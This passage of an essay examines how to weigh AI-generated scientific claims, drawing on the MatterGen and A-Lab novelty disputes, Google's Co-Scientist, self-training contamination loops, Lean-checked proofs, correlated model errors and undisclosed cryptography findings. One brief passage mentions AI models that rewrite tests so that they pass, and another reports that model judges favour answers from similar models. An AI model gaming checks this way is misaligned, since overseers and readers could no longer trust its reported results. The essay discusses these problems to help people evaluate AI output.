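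Readers depend less on the generator's history when a hypothesis is tested on fresh data, meaning data that played no part in suggesting or selecting it. The researchers also need to write down in advance what they will measure, how they will analyse it and what will count as a pass. Otherwise, they could try several analyses and report the one that worked, and the false-pass rate would no longer be 5 per cent. The second test's errors must also be independent of the first's. If both laboratories use the same mislabelled cells, a false hypothesis that passed the first time will probably pass again, and the 72 per cent figure is too high.

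Testing the conditions under which the hypothesis predicts failure also helps. Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, built this into SynAgent, a system of AI agents that runs laboratory equipment. In 18 experiments on growing thin films of a battery material, SynAgent tried conditions it predicted would fail as well as ones it predicted would work. It found an abrupt temperature threshold and a narrow range, 650 to 690 °C, that gave the best crystals. A system that tried only promising temperatures could have produced equally good films without locating the threshold.

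### Predicting the data and fitting them

Philosophers disagree about whether a hypothesis deserves more credit if its author proposed it before seeing the data (*prediction*) than if the author built it to fit the data (*accommodation*). The question comes up for an AI-generated hypothesis whenever the data might have been in the system's training set.

Patrick Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, imagines someone tossing a coin 100 times. One person watches the first 99 tosses, writes down the results and predicts that the last will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results in advance, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. The two lists are identical, and so is the evidence from the tosses. But almost anyone would be much more confident about the second person's final entry, because 99 correct predictions suggest that this person has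 a reliable method, even if nobody knows what it is.

Roger White (2003), in *The Epistemic Advantage of Prediction over Accommodation*, gives a related explanation. If someone designed a theory to fit the data, that explains why it fits. If the theory fits data the theorist did not use, a good explanation is that the theorist has some reliable way of choosing true theories.

Peter Lipton's explanation, in *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991), is that a scientist who knows which answer a theory has to give may be motivated to fudge the theory, adding complications or convenient assumptions until it gives that answer. The scientist can't do this without knowing the answer. Lipton compares this to a double-blind drug trial, which keeps doctors from knowing who received the drug because their expectations might affect what they report.

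Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, connect the advantage of prediction to *overfitting*, a familiar problem in statistics. Measurements contain random errors, and a flexible enough curve can pass through every point by fitting the errors as well as the trend. It will then predict new points badly. In their example, Penny builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, which is evidence that she hasn't overfitted. Annie uses all the data from the start, so there is no such evidence for her theory. But if Annie is known to have used a method that penalises needless complexity, her theory may be as good as Penny's or better, because she built it from more data.

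John Maynard Keynes thought it was irrelevant whether a hypothesis came before or after the data. Hempel similarly held that, from a logical point of view, the support for a hypothesis depends only on what it states and what the data are.

Suppose a language model proposes a formula for the speed of a chemical reaction, and the formula fits 200 published measurements that the model may have seen in training. On Maher's and White's accounts, the fit is hardly any evidence that the model has a good method for finding formulas, because it could have started from the answers. Lipton would check the formula for suspicious extra terms. Hitchcock and Sober would consider how flexible it is, since a formula with two adjustable constants can hardly overfit 200 points, but a neural network with a million adjustable weights easily can. Hempel and Keynes would say the 200 measurements support the formula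 equally whether or not the model had seen them, though they would object to counting the measurements twice, once for building the formula and again for testing it.

The disagreement makes little practical difference for the short formula, since a chemist can see all of it and judge whether it is contrived. It matters much more for the network, which is opaque. Countless other settings of its weights would fit the old measurements equally well but predict different values for the next one, so even a strict follower of Hempel has a reason to want new data.

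*Training-data leakage* occurs when a model's training data includes the data or answers meant for testing it. An apparent prediction may then be accommodation of known results, or recall, and readers cannot tell this from the hypothesis alone. One remedy is to test models on findings published after their training data ends. *BioDisco* (2025) notes that the TruthHypo benchmark divides its material by date. This protects against leakage only if the developers recorded the model's cut-off date correctly and nobody discussed the finding online before it was published.

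### A new compound from 1971

Microsoft's MatterGen, announced in January 2025, is an AI model that proposes new crystals. To demonstrate it, its developers made one of the proposed crystals in the laboratory, an oxide with one tantalum atom for every two chromium atoms. In the predicted structure, tantalum and chromium had separate positions, but in the sample they were mixed at random across those positions. The developers still reported the sample as a new material.

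Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, found that the material had the same structure as an oxide first reported in 1971 that contains equal amounts of the two metals. That oxide was in the reference collection the developers used to screen out known structures, and the training data contained three ordered versions of it. The screening apparently missed the match because crystallographers can describe the same structure in several ways. Juelsholt also reanalysed the developers' measurements and found that tantalum made up 43 per cent of the metal atoms, closer to the known oxide's 50 per cent than to the predicted 33 per cent.

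Juelsholt acknowledges that chemists dispute whether a new ratio in a familiar mixture counts as a new material. He argues that this one doesn't, partly because the known oxide resists compression better, and the developers had selected the compound for that property. But the only other previously reported compounds he identified among MatterGen's published proposals were some iron-based oxides that the developers had themselves described as probably versions of known disordered ones.

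The experiment did confirm that tantalum and chromium form an oxide of this type. The leak undermines a different conclusion, that MatterGen can find compounds nobody knew about. That conclusion depended more on what was in the training data than on the quality of the laboratory work.

### The A-Lab's 41 materials

A larger dispute of this kind began in 2023. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, robots mix and heat powders while software chooses the recipes and interprets the results. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of calculated structures, and the lab's developers had cross-checked them against a similar database from Google DeepMind.

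The A-Lab used X-ray diffraction to find out what a powder contained. X-rays scattered by a crystal produce a series of peaks whose positions and heights depend on how the atoms are arranged. Software compares the measured peaks with those calculated for a proposed structure and adjusts the structure to improve the match.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reviewed the published patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They focused on 36 compounds that the A-Lab had classed as full successes, two of them made with human help, and found at least one of four problems in 35.

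| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measurements very badly | 18 |
| The structure used in the analysis differs from the one predicted | 8 |
| A known disordered version exists, and there is no evidence of the predicted order | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already known | 3 |

The most common problem also explains why a good match could be worth so little. One of the A-Lab's targets was a lead oxide in which, according to the Materials Project's prediction, tin and antimony atoms each keep to their own positions. Chemists had already reported a version in the 1980s in which the two are mixed at random. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost identically, so the two versions have nearly the same calculated pattern. A match with the prediction was therefore about as likely if the powder was the old compound as if it was the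 new one. It multiplied the odds by roughly 1, where the drug test multiplied them by 16. (This oxide and four others on the A-Lab's list are relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.)

The second problem in the table is a literal case of accommodation. The prediction for a magnesium–nickel oxide, Mg₃NiO₄, implied a peak at an angle of about 21 degrees. The measured pattern had no such peak, and the structure file supplied with the results instead described a disordered crystal, which wouldn't produce one. The disordered crystal fits the pattern well, but it belongs to a series of magnesium–nickel oxides that chemists had already studied for years.

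Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later responded to these concerns in *Author Correction*, writing that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, with the other four inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The article is now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, without the word "novel", and gives the result as 36 of 57. It counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success.

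The critics were right that the A-Lab had not discovered 41 materials, and the two sides therefore no longer disagree much about novelty. They still disagree about some of the powders. The correction probably deserves more weight there, because independent reviewers assessed the A-Lab's reanalysis, while Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs and said their own fits were not definitive.

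An editor should have had the same doubts if people had mixed the powders. The way the developers decided what counted as new mattered more than the use of a robot. They treated compounds as new if the Materials Project marked them as "theoretical", which only means that a standard catalogue of known crystals doesn't list them. But that catalogue is missing many known compounds, particularly disordered ones, and X-ray measurements can't show whether somebody made the same powder decades ago.

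### What share of predicted compounds form?

Chemists can estimate what share of predictions are true by trying to make the predicted compounds. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds that three large databases list as stable or nearly so. They counted a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three (9 per cent) met that standard. A fourth formed a new ordered structure that wasn't the predicted one. Ten formed disordered structures related to the predicted ones, and most of the rest formed mixtures.

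Other sources of predictions have done much better or worse. Di Gianluca and colleagues report that Gautier and colleagues made 15 of the 16 compounds they had predicted within one well-understood chemical family. Narayan and colleagues used a similar method for sulphides and selenides, and none of their 15 candidates formed. These predictions came mostly from physical calculations, not generative AI, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

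Suppose the next compound on each list passes a test with 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent false-pass rate. The claim is then more than 99 per cent likely to be true if the list's record is 15 in 16, but only about 61 per cent likely if it is 3 in 34. A referee with identical X-ray results for the two compounds would be right to ask for further evidence only about the one from the list with the weaker record. These records are short, though, and Gautier's applies only to the chemical family in which the team earned it.

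Di Gianluca and colleagues had the same problem with novelty as the A-Lab, although they didn't use AI. Only a later, more thorough search showed them that three of the compounds they had made were already in the literature. The Materials Project had labelled one of them "theoretical" even though it was in the standard catalogue.

### Google's Co-Scientist and the borrowed tails

A *phage* is a virus that infects bacteria. Its shell contains DNA, and its tail attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Because a tail usually fits only one species or strain, most phages infect a narrow range of bacteria. Some stretches of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, spread in a similar way and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They build their own shells but have no tails, so they have to take tails from phages. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London had found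 nearly identical cf-PICIs in different species, including one that appeared in seven, and wanted to know how they had got there.

The team proposed that bacteria release the tailless shells into their surroundings, where the shells pick up spare tails from phages that infect other species. He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization*. Material from *Klebsiella* bacteria, consisting mostly of tailless shells, did not carry the cf-PICI into any other species. The researchers then mixed it with tails from mutant *E. coli* phages that could not make shells. The shells and tails joined into hybrid particles that injected the DNA into other species, and the type of tail determined which species.

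Before publishing this, the team gave the problem to Google's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents built on the Gemini language model that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system took two days, and that its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages to expand their host range. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, the Imperial team's assessment, confirms that this matched the unpublished result. The team looked at the five highest-ranked hypotheses, and some of the others led to new lines of research in its laboratories.

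The result doesn't seem to have leaked. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the team had held it back because of a pending patent, and that the system received only Costa's research question, introduction and list of references. But much of the answer was already in print. Earlier papers had established that cf-PICIs make their own shells and need only tails from phages, that tails largely determine which bacteria a phage can infect, and that phages probably make more tails than they use. A paper that the team published in 2023, and supplied to the system, described cf-PICIs stealing tails, though the researchers then thought this happened only inside a single infected cell. The missing step was that shells could pick up tails outside the cell, from phages of other species. Penadés has said that all the pieces had been published separately and that the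 system put them together.

None of this makes much difference to the hypothesis. Its support comes from the mixing experiment, which would be just as convincing if Co-Scientist had ranked the idea last or had never existed. The AI's agreement adds very little, because the system worked from the team's own publications and made no new observations.

The case is real but limited evidence of the AI's ability. The answer was unknown to the system, so on Maher's account this was a prediction and deserves some credit. Connecting published findings that specialists had not yet connected is also useful, and the researchers themselves had needed further study to give up the idea that tails came from the same cell. But this was only one question, and Penadés explains in Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that the team deliberately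 chose a problem it had already explored. The team could therefore check the AI's answer against its own, but people who know the answer may unintentionally write an introduction that leads towards it. Maria Liakata, a computer scientist quoted by Horizons, called Google's study "more of a showcase paper".

The scientists worked for most of a decade and spent much of that time on experiments. Co-Scientist did no experiments, so it did not do the same work in two days, although people sometimes conclude from the story that it did.

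Gottweis and colleagues also report laboratory tests of drugs that Co-Scientist suggested. For acute myeloid leukaemia, expert oncologists chose five drugs from its 30 top-ranked suggestions, and three of the five reduced the survival of cancer cells. One of these, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in an earlier trial in patients with advanced disease. In a harder test, the system had to propose drugs with no previous laboratory evidence against this leukaemia, and one of the three that experts chose worked. For liver scarring, two of the three targets experts selected led to effective drugs in miniature lab-grown livers.

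These results are encouraging, but they don't provide the figure needed for the table at the start of this section. Three successes out of five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The rates also depend on the experts who picked from Co-Scientist's lists, and someone who tested its suggestions without such help might do worse. A better estimate would come from many questions whose answers are known but unpublished, with human specialists attempting them from the same reading list.

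### Systems that learn from what they accept

A false pass can mislead the people who read about it. Some AI systems also train on their own accepted results, so a false pass can affect what they propose next. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) analyse this mathematically as a loop. The system generates candidates, a checker accepts some of them, the accepted ones go into an archive, and the developers retrain the system on the archive.

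Let *M* be the chance that the next candidate is true and not yet in the archive, and *U* the chance that it is false. The remaining candidates repeat true results that the system has already found. If the checker passes a share *t* of true candidates and a share *f* of false ones, then, as long as repeats within a batch are rare, the false share of new acceptances is about

*fU* / (*tM* + *fU*)

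As the system uses up the easy discoveries, *M* shrinks. The false candidates don't run out in the same way, so a checker that was good enough at first can become inadequate without changing. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the *contamination trap*. The table shows it for a checker that passes 80 per cent of true candidates, when half of all candidates are false.

| Chance that the next candidate is true and new | False share of new acceptances, if 5% of false candidates pass | False-pass rate needed to keep that share to 10% |
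|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7% | 7.1% |
| 4% | 44% | 0.71% |
| 0.4% | 89% | 0.071% |

Someone who judged the system by its early record would be badly misled in the last row. The developers could retest everything before adding it to the archive. In the middle row, requiring two independent passes would cut the false share from 44 to about 5 per cent, but would also reject more true results. This problem doesn't arise if the false-pass rate is exactly zero, as for a sound proof kernel, because no false results pass.

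Retraining makes the errors harder to remove. If each round doubles the chance of generating an accepted result relative to one the system hasn't found yet, that ratio grows 1,024-fold in ten rounds. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that under steady reinforcement of this kind, the system may never find some truths that it could originally have reached. A false result that the checker wrongly accepted can get the same boost, so the system keeps producing it and others like it. Avestimehr and colleagues also prove that pulling each new version back towards a fixed starting distribution, which they call *anchoring*, limits the distortion, but it leaves the false results in the archive.

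This is a simplified model of probabilities, not a simulation of a neural network, and it assumes that nobody goes back to remove mistakes, though scientists sometimes do. Still, it points to a fact about provenance that an ordinary experimental report would leave out, which is whether the generator had trained on earlier claims of the same kind. If it had, ten new proposals that agree with an old result may all be consequences of that result, and their agreement is not independent support for it.

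Human errors can enter training data in the same way. Juelsholt found that in March 2025 the Materials Project listed an oxide with two tantalum atoms per chromium atom as experimentally verified, but gave it a structure that distorts at that composition. MatterGen and similar models train on this database. If one of them proposed a close relative of that oxide, a chemist who took the proposal as confirmation of the entry would count the same mistake twice.

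## Relying on someone else's verification

Very few of the people who now believe the Riemann hypothesis have compiled the proof's 17 million lines of Lean. The rest have read that other people did, and that the kernel accepted the proof. A claim's origin doesn't matter to someone who knows the result of a strict check, but most readers have only someone else's report of that result.

A reported pass can be much weaker evidence than the pass itself. Suppose a kernel never passes a false claim and passes 95 per cent of true ones. It checks claims from two sources, one right 30 per cent of the time and the other 0.1 per cent. The reader hears the results from someone who wrongly reports a pass for one failed claim in a thousand, perhaps after mixing up two files. A claim reported as passed is then about 99.8 per cent likely to be true if it came from the first source, but only about 49 per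 cent likely if it came from the second. Because the reporter can introduce errors that the kernel would not, the reader has to consider where both the report and the claim came from.

### The four-colour theorem and "Simon says"

Philosophers began to argue about this after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border match. Their computer program worked through well over a thousand arrangements of regions, far too many for anyone to check by hand.

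In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had changed what they meant by a proof. A traditional proof is *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and see that it holds. Nobody can do that with the computer's part of the four-color proof. Mathematicians accepted that part because they had good evidence, from engineering and experience, that the program was right and the machine had run it properly. Tymoczko concluded that mathematics had become partly empirical.

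Tymoczko illustrated the point with a story about Simon, a brilliant Martian mathematician. Simon at first publishes ordinary proofs, but later announces results nobody else can follow, and his colleagues start writing "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer has the same form as appealing to Simon, although we have much better grounds for relying on computers.

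Critics replied that none of this was new. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out in 1980 that anyone who accepts a long hand calculation also relies on an empirical belief that the person calculating didn't make a mistake. They seem to be right, but Tymoczko's description of what people trust still holds. That trust has also become easier to justify. In 2005 Georges Gonthier formalised the whole four-colour proof in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, so that people could rely on its general-purpose kernel instead of a program written for one theorem.

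Tyler Burge defended a nearly opposite view in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). Knowledge is *a priori* if its justification does not depend on sense experience. Burge held that when someone reads a colleague's theorem, eyesight only gives them access to the message. They are justified in believing it because people are generally entitled to accept an intelligible message from an apparently rational source, unless there is reason to doubt it. He extended this entitlement to computers, so a person can rely on a computer's result much as they rely on another mind, without first collecting evidence that it works.

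Burge's condition about doubt is the most important part of his account when the source is an AI system. Anyone who has heard of models that rewrite tests to pass them has a reason to doubt a model's own claims, and so loses the entitlement to rely on them. There is less reason to doubt the kernel, though there has been more since July 2026, when it accepted the Collatz "disproof". Burge explains how someone may begin to trust a source, but he gives much less help to an editor who has specific doubts and must decide how much they matter.

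### Proofs that don't need a trusted author

Kenny Easwaran proposed a different standard in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009). A proof is *transferable* if a relevant expert would become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps, without having to trust whoever wrote it. Easwaran used this standard to explain why mathematicians don't accept some extremely reliable evidence as proof.

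His main example is a test for prime numbers. To test an odd number, someone picks a smaller number, called a base, and does a short calculation with the two. A prime passes with every base, while a composite number, one that isn't prime, passes with at most a quarter of them. A number that passes with 20 bases chosen at random is almost certainly prime, because a composite number would pass with all 20 less than once in a trillion times.

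But the printed record is convincing only if the reader believes the author chose the bases at random. The number 2047 is 23 × 89, yet it passes the test with 242 of its 2,046 possible bases. A dishonest author could print those 242 calculations, all of them correct, and leave out the bases that fail. A reader can't tell this from the page, but one who repeats the test with new bases no longer needs to trust the author.

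It is unclear whether a huge Lean proof is transferable. On a strict reading, an expert must be able to consider each step, and no expert could do that for the Riemann proof. The proof does meet the part of the standard that matters here, because an expert can become convinced without trusting Alpöge or Claude, although the expert has to trust Lean's kernel instead.

Duede and Kevin Davey argue in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) that this is good enough. They accept that Appel and Haken's program can give people mathematical knowledge, because it repeats steps of a kind that human mathematicians use. A neural network doesn't work this way, and its opacity is an obstacle to gaining knowledge from its output alone. Duede and Davey propose attaching a proof checker that automates what human checkers do. They conclude that people can then have a priori knowledge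 of the result, even if the network is entirely opaque and the proof is too long for anyone to survey.

Their conclusion applies most clearly to someone who runs the checker. Everyone else also depends on testimony, and calling their knowledge a priori doesn't change how often that testimony is wrong.

### Is a Lean certificate an appeal to authority?

Mathematician Benjamin Friedman wrote *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), a post on the blog Proofs and Prompts, after OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written papers. He says he believes Lean-checked claims, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority".

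Friedman's standard comes from Descartes, who in 1637 set out to accept only what he could not doubt. That is far too strict for everyday life, but Friedman thinks mathematicians can often meet it because they study abstract objects, about which their senses can't mislead them. In an example he borrows from the mathematician David Bessis, someone tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points, fails, and is convinced by the failure that two is the maximum. Friedman also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who concedes only when forced to. Lean automates the sceptic's role. But a person who reads the certificate has not tried to refute anything, and Friedman holds that they do not know the result until they have studied it and convinced themselves.

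He is also troubled that OpenAI listed only itself as the author and that people called the problems solved on the day of the release, before mathematicians could check the solutions.

The best reply is that anyone with the hardware can rerun the check. Simon's colleagues could only accept or reject his word, but a reader who doubts a Lean certificate can download the proof and check it themselves. This also helps people who never run the check. Suppose a company falsely announces that Lean has accepted a proof, and ten strangers try to rebuild it. If each has an even chance of noticing the failure and announcing it, the chance that all ten stay silent is about one in a thousand. This is why the public rebuilding of the Riemann proof was stronger evidence than Anthropic's word.

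The reply does not fully satisfy Friedman, because someone who reruns the check still hasn't followed the argument. But by his standard, most mathematicians don't know most of the theorems they cite. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls that David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each an axiom or a consequence of earlier ones. Mathematicians liked to boast that such proofs made their subject completely objective, while other sciences depended on believing that somebody had done an experiment correctly. Nesterov calls this "a convenient lie", since he knows of no mathematician who ever submitted an article written in Hilbert's system. Mathematicians relied on one another's checking long before Lean, and a check that strangers can repeat is more reliable than most of what they had.

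### What a second checker adds

Ten people who rebuild a proof protect the reader against a false report, but not against a flaw they all share.

The effect of a shared flaw can be calculated from the earlier example, in which 30 per cent of a source's claims are true and a checker passes 95 per cent of the true ones and 2 per cent of the false ones. A claim that passes is about 95 per cent likely to be true. If a second checker has the same rates and passes 95 per cent of the true claims that the first passed, how much its approval adds depends on how often it also passes the false claims that the first passed.

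| Chance that the second checker passes a false claim that fooled the first | The second pass multiplies the odds by | Probability that the claim is true after both passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 47.5 | 99.9% |
| 20% | 4.75 | 99.0% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 97.0% |
| 95% | 1 | 95.3% |

If the checkers' errors are independent, about one accepted claim in 1,000 is wrong. At 60 per cent, about one in 33 is wrong, and in the last row the second checker adds nothing. Each checker's own false-pass rate is 2 per cent in every row, so you can't tell these cases apart from their separate records without testing both checkers on the same false claims.

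Checkers that share code can share a flaw, as the official Lean kernel and lean4lean did. Checkers can also share an input. When six kernels check the same formal statement, the sixth acceptance adds no assurance that someone translated the theorem correctly.

Language models share much of their training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but the most accurate models made strongly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber, Auzina and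 colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that a model acting as a judge favours answers from models that resemble it.

These measurements are of 2025 models, and the 60 per cent figure can't be used in the table because it measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The table needs the chance that the second model is fooled when the first one is. Still, the measurements are good evidence against treating errors as independent. Adding more models may not help much. If 1 per cent of false claims contain a mistake that every model overlooks, a claim from this source can't be more than about 98 per cent likely to be true, however many models approve it.

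The mathematician Najib Idrissi describes a sensible practice in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026). He gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. He does not count their agreement as independent confirmation, but their objections often save him time. An objection is useful even from an unreliable model, because a person can check the step in question.

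Idrissi also asks how anyone would know that a reliable system was still reliable if people stopped checking it. An update or a new subject could change its error rate. A laboratory or company whose reports have always been accurate could also become less reliable, so somebody has to keep auditing a sample from each source even when the audits no longer find many errors.

### A discovery that outsiders can't check

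In all these cases a determined reader could have run the check, but readers could not check the claim that Anthropic (2026) published jointly with OpenAI on 5 December. It said that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Johnson (2026) reported the next day, in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards or explained whether the weaknesses break them completely or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

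Officials had spoken first. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes a statement of 2 December in which the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies reported that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems now in use but posing no "immediate and widespread threat". A day later Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

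Also that week, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on *post-quantum* standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, on 30 November. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. The cryptographers could assess it themselves because the work was public. Anthropic and OpenAI say the secret weaknesses are unrelated to this attack.

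An outsider who accepts the joint statement accepts several claims, and the support for them is uneven.

| Claim | Who has vouched for it in public | What an outsider is trusting |
|---|---|---|
| The weaknesses are real | Both companies, the US agencies and the NCSC | That at least one of them checked the mathematics properly |
| Researchers found them while testing AI models | Mainly the companies | The companies' account of their own work |
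| The two companies found them separately | The companies | The same |
| The US post-quantum standards are unaffected | The companies | Their judgement of how far the attacks extend |
| There is no immediate threat | Everyone above | A judgement about who else could find and use the weaknesses |

The claim that the weaknesses exist has the best support. Companies have reasons to make their models look powerful, but these two took their findings to agencies whose expert code-breakers could have contradicted them. The British confirmation is a second check if the NCSC's own mathematicians worked through the attack, but it mostly repeats the first if they only read an American summary. Whitehouse's unqualified "valid" suggests they did more than that, but he gave no public account of how they checked.

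"Separately" is also less informative than it sounds, because the companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. Their findings would support each other only if they had, since otherwise each weakness was found by only one company.

The AI's part in the discovery is even harder to confirm. A government mathematician can verify that an attack works without learning whether a model devised it alone or an expert guided every step. The answer matters a great deal to anyone who cites the episode as evidence of what AI can do, but not to someone whose data the cryptography protects.

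The assurance that there is no immediate threat is a forecast, so publishing the mathematics would not settle it. The people offering it also had a reason to calm the public, because cryptocurrencies plunged during a week of conflicting warnings, according to Caputo and colleagues. The companies' plans give the assurance some support. They now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. This expensive change is roughly what one would expect from people who think the problem is serious but will not do damage this month.

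Most people got the news third-hand, and some of it changed in the retelling. Tangermann (2026) quotes the NSA accurately in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, but the headline does not match the agency's statement, which referred only to discoveries that "impact the security" of some systems. Abrams (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that on 6 December the foundation behind the Ethereum blockchain warned that today's computers could attack a system used by some privacy apps. The date alone is no reason to count that warning as confirmation of the companies' findings.

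How much trust a reader needs depends on the decision. An engineer at a bank can start moving to the new standards without believing any of this, because the danger from quantum computers was already reason enough. The NCSC had set a 2030 deadline for the most important systems and has not changed it. But a journal editor asked to publish a paper claiming that a particular standard is broken would have no basis for deciding whether to publish it.

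Outside experts could examine such a discovery in confidence and report what they found. One group that might do this is the Cryptography Incident Review Group, 21 cryptographers who serve in a personal capacity. It aims to review advances in code-breaking and advise on how to disclose them. Its website lists its first statement as forthcoming. Two of its members, Alessandro Chiesa and Giacomo Fenzi, have worked with Anthropic on another project. A reader who wants a check independent of the companies should know this, though it is no reason to doubt the two members.

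### Proving something without revealing it

Cryptographers also have a way to verify some secret claims without relying on a panel. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. It is a kind of interactive proof, and Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised a well-known example in the 1980s. Suppose a prover has found a way to colour a complicated map with only three colours, which is impossible for many maps, and wants to keep the colouring secret:

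1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random, so that all the red regions might become blue, and locks each region's colour in its own box.
2. The verifier chooses two neighbouring regions.
3. The prover opens those two boxes, and the verifier checks that the colours differ.
4. They repeat the process many times, with a new shuffle each time.

If no valid colouring exists, at least one pair of neighbours must fail. On a map with 100 borders, the verifier has at least a 1 per cent chance of choosing that pair in each round, so a cheating prover has less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 1,400 rounds. The verifier sees only two different colours chosen at random, and could have made those up without the prover's help. In practice, encryption replaces the boxes. Bischoff explains in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that any proof that can be verified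 can be converted into a zero-knowledge proof.

Google used the method in March 2026, after its researchers had designed a quantum algorithm that would break elliptic curve cryptography, a common form of encryption, with far less computing power than earlier estimates had suggested. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that they wanted others to be able to verify the result without giving attackers a roadmap. They therefore released a zero-knowledge proof that they had a suitable circuit, or sequence of quantum operations, with 1,175 error-corrected quantum bits and a few million basic operations. Aaronson, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, put "publish" in quotation marks when describing this.

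Google's proof turned out to be unreliable as a check, though no one had found fault with the claim it supported. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company exploited bugs in Google's software to produce a proof of a nonexistent circuit that beat Google's on every measure. One version of the circuit supposedly used none of a type of operation that the calculation requires. Google fixed the software, and its scientific claims were unaffected. But for about two weeks, anyone who trusted the proof was relying on the honesty of Google's researchers, which the proof was supposed to make unnecessary. Bischoff adds that the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days.

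If one of the weaknesses allowed a practical attack, Anthropic and OpenAI could have demonstrated it even more simply. The widely used RSA system, for example, depends on the difficulty of factorising large numbers. A company that could factorise them could invite outsiders to choose a number and then publish its factors, which anyone can check by multiplying them. But an attack that would still take centuries to run can't be demonstrated this way. A zero-knowledge proof could cover such an attack in principle, but it hides only the reasons for a statement. The statement itself has to be public, and an informative one would reveal which standard is weak. The companies have chosen not to reveal that.

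Zero-knowledge proofs can also establish provenance. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system in which a company commits to a particular model and later proves that a given response came from it. The proof would work even if the response were false, so it does not verify what the model wrote. It could, however, support a claim that a government briefing leaves open, that a particular model produced the text of an attack. Even then, an expert might have supplied most of the idea in the prompt.

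## What a verified claim can still lack: human understanding

A reader can be certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true without knowing why. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard's comment from the week the proof appeared: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Some critics accept that AI-generated results like this one are correct but still object to how they came about. Further checking would not answer their objection, because it has nothing to do with false-pass rates.

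### Answers and solutions

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (December 2026), the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that mathematicians value a proof because it gives them a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since any of them can in principle go through it alone. They say a proof must therefore be intelligible, so that mathematicians can grasp its ideas, and shareable, so that experts can pass those ideas on, and they think the Riemann result is neither.

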